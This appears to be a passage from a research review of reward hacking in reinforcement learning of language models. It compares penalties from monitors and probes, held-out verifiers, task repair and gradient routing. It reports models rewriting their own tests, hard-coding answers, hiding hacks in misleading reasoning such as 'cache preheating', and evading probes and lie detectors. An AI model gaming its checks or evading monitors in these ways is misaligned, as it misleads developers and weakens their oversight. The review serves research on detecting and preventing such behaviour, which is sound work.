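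The researchers also tested whether the advantage calculation explains these outcomes. For each of 39 runs, they used the starting model to calculate the total advantage hacks would receive on about 1,000 problems. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether hacking would persist or disappear in 33 runs. They had recorded the prediction in advance for 16 of the runs, and 13 of those predictions were correct.

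### Held-out problems and held-out verifiers

In both environments, the strong verifier that corrected the reward also measured the hack rate. It labelled every rollout for measurement, but only some of its verdicts affected training. The verifier still wasn't held out, because training had already selected for work it accepts, and its blind spots are the same on rollouts it didn't penalize.

Li and colleagues did use held-out problems, which the model had not trained on. After training with low-pass groups first, hacks made up 0.1–0.3% of responses to new LeetCode problems, compared with 49–62% after training with random order. This shows that what the model learned carried over to other tasks. By contrast, a held-out verifier is one whose verdicts have not entered the reward on any problem. It can reveal wrong work that the training checks accept on both old and new problems.

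The model that has learned to ignore leap years might be tested on a held-out problem that asks for the number of days between two dates. If the problem's tests also leave out leap days, the faulty code passes and the developer sees good performance. An engineer who tries 29 February finds the error, even on a problem from the training set.

The missing verifier matters more in some environments than in others. In Countdown-Code, the strong check computes whether the expression uses the given numbers and reaches the target, which is the whole task, so it is unlikely to miss an error. The digit experiment by Moya and colleagues also used exact labels. In LeetCode, the strong check is a test suite, which can omit cases that matter. Each problem has its own suite, but the suites come from the same dataset and may omit similar cases. The strongest evidence for training on the audit therefore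 comes from tasks where the audit makes almost no mistakes, and a developer loses little by giving up the audit's independence in those tasks.

Li and colleagues also counted the responses that defined their own tests, whether or not the code was correct, which partly fills the gap in LeetCode. The reward didn't penalize a correct solution for defining its own tests, and the count doesn't depend on what the real test suite accepts. In the last ten steps, 84–95% of responses defined their own tests under random order, compared with 0.1–0.4% when low-pass groups came first. With low-pass groups first, the model had largely stopped using the trick, even in solutions that would have passed without it.

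A developer who measures only the hack rate on easy problems can miss this behaviour. On the easiest third of a set of held-out problems, models trained with random order hacked in 1.9% of responses, but 98.6% of their responses defined their own tests. Their code was usually right on these problems, so the trick was rarely needed. On the hardest third, where more of the code was wrong, the hack rate was 31.8%.

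But the count covers only one known trick, so it can't show whether the model has begun to write faulty code that the real tests miss. The reflected penalty even increases the incentive to write such code. In the group with two hacks and two apparently correct solutions, it raises the advantage of the apparently correct ones from +2.25 to +3.00, whether or not they are actually correct.

Li and colleagues treat the strong verifier as reliable, but warn that a verifier with blind spots would push the model toward those blind spots. Monitors are likely to have them, since *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models can evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether hacking returns after more than 40 steps, or whether the results hold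 for larger models.

A defender of training can answer that the strong verifier doesn't create these errors, because the weak verifier already accepts them. In the earlier example, the hidden suite caught 300 of an estimated 316 hacks among 900 accepted rollouts. Removing those 300 would leave 584 correct rollouts and 16 hacks, so the hacked share would fall from 35% to under 3%. Training on the hidden suite would raise the hacked share above its original level only if undetected hacks grew to more than 35% of accepted rollouts. That margin is large, but the developer couldn't tell from the two suites how much of it remained.

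To find out, the developer needs a check that stayed outside the reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, measures hacks with held-out tests, a language model judge and a detector for edits to the test files, and compares these methods with human review. The judge worked well in unambiguous cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The study didn't involve training on any of these checks, but a developer could put the test suite in the reward and have the judge or human reviewers examine a random sample of the work that passes.

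## The case for repairing the task instead of scoring with the audit check

A developer can act on an audit without using it to compute the reward. If an engineer finds that a date function earned reward despite ignoring leap years, the developer can add 29 February to the training tests and keep the engineer's verdicts out of the reward. The finding then affects training only through a change to the task, which anyone can compare with the task's description.

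*A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, mentions several such repairs: improving the reward, limiting what the model can do (for instance, by stopping it from editing the tests), and removing bad tasks. The post also recommends making high-quality audits cheaper, so that developers can use them to find fixes that work across many tasks instead of training on oversight signals that may be fragile.

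### One repair, step by step

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task with a typical flaw. Given a number a, the program must compute the bitwise XOR and AND of a with every smaller number b, and return the largest greatest common divisor that any b gives for the two results. If a is one less than a power of two, the right answer is the largest divisor of a other than a itself. The public examples used 3 and 7, which are prime, so the answer was 1 both times. The model learned to return 1 for every number of this form, which is wrong for 15, where the answer is 5.

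Suppose a held-out check rejects one of these solutions. An engineer reads the solution and finds that it passed the tests because they contain no composite number of this form. The engineer can then look at other tasks with only two or three sample cases, which probably have similar gaps.

The engineer then adds a test with a = 15 and the expected answer 5, and confirms that a correct solution passes and the hack fails. From then on, the new test runs on every rollout, including those the audit would have missed.

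Next, training restarts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the hack appeared. Closing the loophole stops the reward for the hack, but the model may keep using it. After the repair, a hack earns the same reward as any other failure, so training discourages it only when another attempt in the same group succeeds.

Lu and colleagues started repairing tasks after a model had already learned to hack, without a clean restart. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model hacked in 85.7% of attempts on held-out tasks that still had their loopholes. A model trained with repairs from the beginning never hacked on those held-out tasks.

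Finally, the developer runs the audit again. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, explains that training moves a model's behaviour toward the cases the verifier judges wrongly, so a correction made once stops holding after the next round.

### How much hardening reduces exploits

The Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how closing loopholes affects finished models. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek a shell, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. The models processed data, searched logs, sped up programs and reconstructed datasets, as single tasks or in chains. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the results on hidden data. Separately, fixed rules searched the activity logs for exploits, such as editing a check or inventing an intermediate result. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found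 three false alarms and no missed exploits.

The original setup followed common practice, with grading scripts and metadata in places the agent could read. Thaman then tried four changes, first one at a time and then together:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| Recomputation of intermediate results | 4.4% |
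| No access to metadata and other files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's reach, with strict rules for output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each change had removed its share of exploits independently, about 1.3% would have remained, and the combination left slightly fewer. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The per-model rates on standard tasks average about 4.6%, so the 6.5% baseline presumably includes harder tasks or longer chains.

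The experiment shows that much of the hacking depended on simple flaws that a developer can fix. It doesn't show how long the fixes would last under training, because Thaman trained none of the models in the hardened environment. Training would give a model many more attempts to find the remaining flaws. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit rate also rose from 13.9% to 22.3% when Thaman made the honest work harder and left the loopholes unchanged. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluations improve too.

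### Repair while the model trains

Lu and colleagues ran the missing training experiment, using a model instead of an engineer to make the repairs. They trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B for 160 steps on 256 code repositories with eight kinds of flaw, such as editable tests and exposed answers. Qwen3-4B had already been trained on 3,000 examples of hacking and 8,000 honest ones.

A detector looked for evidence of hacking in what the code did, such as changing a test or reading an answer file. A flagged rollout kept its reward, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, tried to patch the task. A patch took effect only if it left the task description and existing assertions intact, made the hack fail, and let known good solutions pass.

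The conditions also protect against false alarms. If the detector flags a correct solution, a patch must make that solution fail while other correct solutions pass. When the correct solutions all behave the same way on the tests, no patch can do both, so the task stays unchanged. The detector raised 448 false alarms in two of the runs, and none led to a patch. When the researchers instead used the same detector to set penalties, it also flagged correct programs that ran too slowly, so more than ten correct solutions lost their reward for every real hack penalized.

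The table compares repair with other responses. The held-out tasks kept their loopholes, and the last column counts only correct solutions.

| Response to hacking | Hack rate during training | Hack rate on held-out tasks | Held-out tasks solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from the execution detector | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
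| Penalty from exact audits with a 30% budget | 0.17% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Removal of flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repair before training only | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair during training | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The execution detector's penalty prevented hacking about as well as repairing the tasks did. But the model learned more with repair, because it could keep practising on difficult tasks without losing rewards to false alarms. Removing flagged tasks instead left only 5 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

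Repair before training fixed only nine tasks. When the researchers copied those fixes to similar tasks, covering 192 repositories in all, hacking nearly disappeared and the model solved 41.7% of the held-out tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding a fix that worked in many places. This was easier than it might be elsewhere, because the 256 repositories shared only eight kinds of flaw. Most comparisons rest on a single run per condition, because the 20 runs were spread across nearly 20 conditions.

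The detector still influences what the model learns, because a loophole it misses continues to earn reward. It missed the trick of returning 1 because the code touched no forbidden file. Lu and colleagues caught such tricks with another check, which ran the passing solutions on new inputs and looked for disagreements. On 32 tasks with sparse tests, this reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%.

Which flaws are fixed can matter as much as how many. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. The average hacked share started at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, but ended at 16% when it was the same for all of them, with large differences between runs. Because the problems share the model's parameters, accepting a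 wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. An audit should therefore record which mistakes recur across tasks, as well as how many there are.

Developers can repair a task and still use a check to score it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing both. The developers graded in a separate environment and removed project history that could reveal the solution, but they also used a judge model to give successful hacks zero reward. Other judges looked for broken tasks and gaps in the tests, and the developers used those findings to diagnose task quality.

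### "Add, don't replace"

Some flaws will remain unfixed, and two other methods limit how a monitor's verdicts can change the model. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* calls one of them "add, don't replace". Suppose a monitor flags 5% of a model's actions. The developer trains the model to respond well after a flag, instead of training it to avoid being flagged.

In one version, the developer prompts the model to try again without the misbehaviour, rewards the second attempt according to the monitor, and blocks all gradients from the first. In the other, the developer trains against the monitor using a *LoRA*, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The original model makes the first attempt, and the LoRA is active only for the retry.

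The monitor then still flags about 50 of 1,000 actions, and the developer knows which ones need attention. But the monitor is no longer useful for judging the retries. If 45 of the 50 pass on the second attempt, the developer needs a different check to tell how many are honest corrections. Misbehaviour that the monitor missed the first time is never retried.

The first attempt isn't fully protected either. In the version without a LoRA, both attempts use the same parameters, so what the model learns from retries may change its first attempts. The post argues, without an experiment, that the developer would notice the 5% rate falling and could switch to a LoRA. But the fall alone wouldn't show whether the model had become more honest or harder to catch.

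### Gradient routing

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the other method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They freeze a model's original parameters and add two sets of new neurons, the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*. Both adapters are active while the model attempts the target tasks. A rollout that the monitor flags keeps its reward but updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Any other rollout updates both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

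The deployed model will have only the retain adapter, so the method also includes *anchor* steps, which train the model without the forget adapter, ideally on tasks that can't be hacked.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment in which the model can rewrite its own test. The monitor caught only tests rewritten to accept everything. It missed two other hacks, removing the rule that each number may appear only once and substituting an easier problem. With a penalty for detected hacks, the model stopped using the one the monitor caught and instead removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts, which a developer relying on this monitor would not have noticed.

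With gradient routing, the full model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of rollouts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero. In a version of the task that allowed no hacks, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing made a difference, because hacking stayed at about 22% when the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one.

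The monitor's verdicts don't change the reward on the target tasks, so a hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor detects it. But the verdicts determine which parameters each rollout updates. A missed hack updates the retain adapter, so it can survive when the forget adapter is deleted. In Countdown-Code, the undetectable hacks never became common, probably because the model was already earning its reward with the detectable one. Ward and colleagues suggest two further explanations for the method's success, but describe their evidence for them as limited. The method can fail if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to the missed ones.

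In some experiments, the monitor was also not fully separated from the reward. In six toy environments with a much smaller model, the anchor steps penalized flagged rollouts, though on far fewer samples than ordinary penalty training. Without anchor steps, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties fail and didn't test language models as monitors in reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how often a developer would need the method.

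### Checks that a developer can replace

A developer can use an audit for repairs more freely when it can be replaced. Once an engineer has moved the case a = 15 into the training tests, it no longer works as a hidden test, but the engineer can write new cases with 63 or 255. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants its loopholes in a wrapper around an ordinary task, so a designer could likewise change the loophole and keep the task.

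Replacement still takes work. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, no longer gave a meaningful signal, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. New tests help only if they catch errors the old ones missed.

A developer may not be able to replace readable reasoning. If training has made the chain of thought misleading, a new monitor that reads it will have the same problem as the old one. In one run, Lu and colleagues penalized rollouts flagged by a monitor that read the full output. The share of passing rollouts whose code matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. For example, the model described copying stored answers as "cache preheating". After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the hacks.

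Probes may be easier to replace, since newly fitted ones still worked in the experiment described earlier. But they wouldn't help if training made the activations themselves misleading, as Schoen feared.

A developer who loses a hidden test has to spend time writing another, but losing readable reasoning could weaken oversight on every task at once. Developers should therefore be careful even about using the reasoning to find tasks that need repair. Suppose the model hacks two similar tasks, and its reasoning mentions the hack on only one. The developer repairs that task, but the other still rewards the hack, so over time training favours hacks that the reasoning doesn't reveal. For this reason, Lu and colleagues triggered repairs based only on what the code did.

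### What repair costs

Manual repair is slow. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each. When Rajan then had a model attack 100 of the remaining tasks, 23 still accepted a hack.

Models work faster, but their repairs need checking. Rajan had a model write tests to block known hacks in SWE-bench Verified. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. In a run without a filter for such tests, a judge model rated 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Results were much better when Rajan counted a repair only if the correct solution passed the new test and the wrong one failed. A model wrote such a test for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the training data of an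 open coding agent.

For the other 34 it didn't, and some flaws have no purely technical fix. One scientific grader accepted a map of a physical quantity even after Rajan multiplied its values by 1.34. Before the developer can tighten the grader, an expert has to decide how much error the method may have. Until then, the developer can remove the task, but the model then misses whatever it could have learned from it.

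Restarting can waste a large part of the training. In Lu and colleagues' run without countermeasures, hacking was rare for the first 50 steps and rose sharply around step 72. A developer who discovered this at step 160 and returned to step 50 would discard 110 steps, more than two thirds of the run. Frequent audits reduce the amount of discarded training. When the researchers delayed each repair by 20 or 50 steps, average hacking during training stayed below 0.4%, because the fixes still arrived before the sharp rise. With the longer delay, however, the model solved 39.2% of held-out tasks instead of 46.7%.

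A more basic objection is that repairing tasks until the audit finds nothing also optimizes against the audit. In the earlier example, repairing every loophole the hidden suite reveals would leave the estimated 16 hacks it can't detect. The suite would then report no hacks, just as it would if it were used to set the reward.

Repair puts less pressure on the check. A penalty can act on each of the 40,960 rollouts in a 160-step run, whereas Lu and colleagues closed all their loopholes with 11 patches and copies of them. Each patch also had to fit the task description, so it couldn't simply encode the detector's mistakes. Even so, every round of repairs makes the audit weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues measured hacking with a separate correctness check, so their results didn't rely on the detector. Neither the repair model nor the training run could access that check, except in the run that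 tested exact audits.

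## Does training on a check teach the task or the check's blind spots?

Once a test suite sets the reward, its results can't show whether the model has learned the task or the suite's blind spots. To find out, researchers can choose tasks where they know which rollouts are right and use that knowledge only for measurement.

In the 2025 OpenAI experiment mentioned earlier, the model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning stopped showing it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) starts from this experiment. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports something similar for coding tasks. Models trained against several different monitors all ended with low monitor scores, but some did almost nothing except hack.

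### Probes and judges as penalties

Wong and colleagues studied when this happens and what prevents it. They trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, so the monitors had only the response to go on. They ran each condition with ten random seeds, in three environments where the model learns to hack without any prompting or preparatory training:

- **Coding.** The model solves LeetCode problems and can replace the function that tests its code, the same loophole that Li and colleagues used.
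- **Medical advice.** A patient asks a question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion is a hack.
- **Biographies.** The reward combines scores for accuracy, detail and quality, but counts detail twice. A detailed biography made up mostly of invented facts is a hack.

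In the coding environment, the researchers first tried two ordinary monitors. One was a probe they trained on examples of deception from other datasets. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3-235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. A flagged rollout lost 3 points, as many as a correct solution earned.

Most runs still ended in hacking, usually with more hacks than correct solutions. The trained model solved slightly more problems than the original model with the judge's penalty and slightly fewer with the probe's penalty. Training in a version without the loophole gave much better results.

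Wong and colleagues then replaced the real monitors with simulated ones. They randomly flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. On labelled responses from earlier runs, the real probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. Yet the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacks and at preserving what the model learned about the task.

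### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction behind this result, between random and systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the task or response, such as the answer's format.

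The fixed test suite without 29 February makes a systematic error. Drawing new test dates for each rollout wouldn't make the error random in this sense. Forty dates drawn from a four-year span include 29 February less than 3% of the time, so a function that ignores the leap day would still pass far more often than other faulty functions.

Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ₊ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₋. A right response then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊, so the difference is

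J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random errors only scale the training signal by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If both rates are 10%, J is 0.8. At 30% it is 0.4, and at 50% the signal disappears. While J is positive, right answers still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, and all kinds of wrong answer get the same average reward. With a systematic error, a wrong answer in the check's blind spot always gets the same reward as a right one.

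The same reasoning helps to explain the results with penalties. In the coding environment, a hack earns 3.5 points: 3 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles. Around the time hacking broke out, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average. The hack's lead of 1.95 shrinks by 3 points times the difference between how often the monitor flags hacks and how often it flags honest work. Wong and colleagues give the calculation for the 90% monitor, and the other rows follow from the flag rates of each monitor before training:

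| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest responses flagged | Average lead of a hack over an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +1.95 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | −0.45 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | +0.04 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | +0.71 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | +0.75 |

Part of the real monitors' failure can therefore be explained without evasion. They missed a third to a half of hacks from the start, so hacking still increased reward on average. Accuracy hides this because it also counts the honest responses that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The 90% monitor may have succeeded as much because it caught many hacks as because its errors were random.

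The 70% monitor is better evidence that randomness matters. At the start it deterred hacking less than the judge and about as much as the probe, but it did at least as well as either. Its flag rates were fixed during training, while the real monitors' rates could change. In the first three seeds, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and judges not used in training also lost accuracy on the same responses. Still, the averages don't fully explain the results, since by this calculation hacking should have been worthwhile under the 70% monitor too.

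### Error rates measured in advance

Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect of systematic errors by adding them to an exact verifier. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the verifier rejected every correct answer in a certain format, because the models soon stopped using that format.

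Systematically accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, it was accepting almost everything by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing a particular word, accuracy levelled off with one word and fell almost to zero with another.

The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied the word. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that an exact verifier would give to responses containing a given pattern. A positive value means that these responses are right more often than average. Common patterns with a positive value tended to stop progress, while common patterns with a negative value destroyed the skill. Rare patterns with a negative value faded away. Similarly, in the analysis by Moya and colleagues, rare hacks can become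 less frequent relative to correct work.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict any of these results. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse. Wong and colleagues found a similar mismatch among judges. Before training, the judge GLM 5.1 was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-235B, at 85.2% against 85.7%. But the model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, while the one trained against Qwen3-235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally held up better, but letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B and made GLM 5.1 worse.

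These results limit what developers can infer from studies that find verifier noise harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) mentions experiments in which random error rates of up to 15% did little damage, but points out that a real test suite's errors recur on the same tasks. A developer who samples a suite's verdicts and finds 5% of them wrong still needs to know whether the model can trigger those errors on purpose.

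### How strong the penalty should be

A monitor can't stop a profitable hack if it rarely changes the reward, but if it dominates the reward, the model may learn mainly to satisfy it. Wong and colleagues measured this balance by dividing the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps of training. If a 3-point penalty falls on a tenth of rollouts and the other rewards average 1.1, the ratio is about 0.27. They varied the ratio by changing the penalty's weight, the threshold for a flag and how the score affected the reward.

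Settings with a higher ratio led to hacking in fewer runs (r = −0.65). Weak penalties and high thresholds didn't stop hacking at all. In those runs the model didn't need to evade the monitor, because hacking increased its reward even with an occasional penalty.

Models also evaded probes more when signals were stronger. A model can evade a probe by using hacks that the probe already misjudges, or its activations can change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues call the second *representation drift*. They measured it by running the same responses through the trained and original models and subtracting the original's probe score from the trained model's. In the penalty runs, the model first learned hacks that the probe already missed, and drift followed once hacking was common.

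Signal strength correlated weakly with drift (r = −0.24), where a negative drift means lower probe scores. Squaring the two correlations, both statistically significant, suggests that signal strength accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. For judges, the ratio varied too little for a useful analysis.

Very strong penalties could make training fail. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into responses that received low probe scores but solved nothing.

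One run shows that a penalty can prevent hacking and still damage the check. The researchers set the probe to flag so readily that it marked about 60% of responses at the start, all false alarms. The model never took up hacking, and by step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing. But when the researchers ran hacks from earlier runs through the trained model, the probe caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before training. A developer who looked only at the hack rate would have seen no problem, although the probe would probably have missed about half of any later hacks.

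Wong and colleagues got a similar result with a probe trained on hacks from the coding environment itself. They built it from the outputs of three unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty. It suppressed hacking in repeats of those three runs and in seven new ones. The repeated runs showed no drift, but the new ones showed about as much as runs with the original probe. Training the probe on data from the coding environment therefore helped control behaviour, but didn't keep the probe reliable as a measure of hacking in new runs.

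### Screening instead of penalties

Screening out flagged rollouts avoids some of this pressure. Screening with a probe eliminated representation drift in the coding environment, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. Screening with a judge did not help.

Screening was unreliable even with a perfect detector. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every hack, and 4 of 10 runs still ended in hacking. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its code was wrong, so the training data still included correct solutions that replaced the test function, as well as failed attempts to replace it.

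Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains two hacks, two correct solutions that also replace the test function, and twelve ordinary failures. Screening removes the two hacks. Among the remaining 14, the two correct solutions get an advantage of about +2.45, so the update reinforces replacing the test function along with writing correct code. On a harder problem, the same behavior produces a hack. A penalty would at least have given the two hacks a negative advantage.

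Screening protects a probe better than it prevents hacking. To do both, the monitor must also flag behaviour that leads to hacks, even when the code is correct. Wong and colleagues therefore later combined screening with a low threshold, which flags more honest work but also catches more failed or unnecessary uses of a trick.

### What better designs achieved

The researchers made three changes in the medical and biography environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold, replaced hard tasks with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or screened with a probe.

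The easier tasks reflect a result from the coding environment. All unmonitored runs on the hard problems, 20% of which the model initially solved, ended in hacking. On easier problems, 49% of which it initially solved, only 60% of runs did. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made almost no difference, so they hadn't merely delayed hacking. When the model solves more problems honestly, training has more correct work to reinforce before the model finds a hack.

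In medical advice, the first probe caught 18% of hacks and had no effect on the hack rate. Lowering the threshold raised the share of hacks caught to 75%, but also raised the share of honest responses flagged from 10% to 48%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 62% to 61%. With all the changes combined, the hack rate was 22.4 percentage points lower than without a monitor, and medical performance fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered hacking by 23.2 points without a loss of performance. Both reduced hacking to the level of training without the loophole.

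The biography results were more mixed. An ordinary judge didn't reduce hacking, while the improved judge suppressed it completely, lowering it by 86.2 points. The improved probe lowered it by only 9 points. That probe had detected 68% of invented facts in its own dataset but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training.

Suppressing the hack also taught the model less of the task than repairing the reward did. Before training, a reference article supported 23% of the factual claims in the model's biographies. Training with the loophole lowered this to 11%, and the improved judge raised it to 32%. Training with the repaired reward, which had no loophole, raised it to 49%.

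In their abstract for the ICML conference, Wong and colleagues report that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The later version says that hacking returned to its level before training "in some interventions", which fits the weak biography probe better. It also says that no method removed hacking entirely without losing some performance.

### Crediting too much or too little

It also matters whether a check's mistakes favour acceptance or rejection. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of mistake in a task where the true quality of every rollout could be computed.

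In this task, rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role. The model receives a decision and must name the features that led to it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a program can test them all and find each smallest set of features that fixes the decision regardless of the other features' values. The exact score rises when the model names features in such a set and falls when it names irrelevant ones.

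The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact score, and then against several flawed versions of it. The exact program scored every rollout in all runs, but it set the reward only in the runs that trained against the exact score. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two seeds.

| Verifier used for the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
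| No further training | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Over-credits: ignores irrelevant features if the named ones fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Over-credits: counts relevant features only | 0.692 |
| Under-credits: misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Under-credits: misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Under-credits: misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |

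Training with either over-crediting verifier made the model worse. The first verifier scored it at 0.940 on new examples, when its true score was 0.667. A developer who saw only the verifier's score would have concluded that training had gone very well.

The under-crediting verifiers could do as much damage overall. Their errors were random, but misreading each of ten features 15% of the time affects about 80% of rollouts, far more than getting 15% of whole verdicts wrong. But their scores were lower than the true ones, which would have given the developer a reason to investigate.

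To compare the two kinds fairly, Arunkumar and colleagues adjusted for how often each verifier misled training. Let s be its *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and u the share of training steps in which the rollouts' rewards differ, so that the model can learn something. The loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

loss = β × s × u,

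with β = 1.81 for verifiers that over-credit and 0.77 for those that under-credit. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted losses are 0.22 and 0.09. Errors that over-credit were therefore about 2.3 times as damaging for the same amount of misranking. The researchers' explanation is that over-crediting rewards a bad habit the model can learn, while under-crediting mostly withholds reward from good work. In some runs over-crediting also limited its own effect, because every rollout in a group came to earn the same reward and learning stopped.

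In a second implementation, the ratio was 3.2, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference replicated better than its size. The first over-crediting verifier lowered the true score in all ten of the new runs, by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Several attempts to explain the smaller effect failed.

Not every imperfect verifier did harm. In one run, a language model scored the explanations. Its early scores were too high, and the researchers informally expected the model being trained to exploit this. But the judge usually ranked explanations correctly, with a selection error of 0.09, and the final true score was 0.865, about the same as with exact training. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a check that inflates all their scores equally changes little.

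Studies disagree about how much harm a check does by rejecting correct work. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic rejections only delayed learning, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics problems in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones. A strict check also reduces the model's practice on hard tasks, as Lu and colleagues saw when correct but slow programs were penalized. A strict check is safer mainly when the alternative has a blind spot that the model can learn to exploit.

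### Choosing a check to train on

Testing a check should therefore start with whether the model can learn to produce bad work that the check accepts. A short trial run shows this better than a fixed set of examples, if another source of truth scores the results. The check should also catch most hacks from the start, and when it errs, it should preferably reject good work rather than accept bad work. These properties ought to raise R in the selection model, though none of the experiments measured it.

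Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, propose similar conditions for training with probes that detect lies. They consider it safest when the probe catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest reference model, and a monitor held out of training checks for evasion. They also recommend training on answers written in advance, because a model trained on its own attempts can learn which lies the probe misses.

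In their experiments, an undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, so by this rough calculation the truth earns more once the detector catches over a third of lies. But models trained with GRPO lied in most of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, which suggests that they learned to choose lies the detector would miss.

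Developers of agents can't easily meet all of these conditions. Agents learn from their own attempts, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models now use weaker penalties for moving away from the reference model. Such a penalty also helps only if the reference model is honest.

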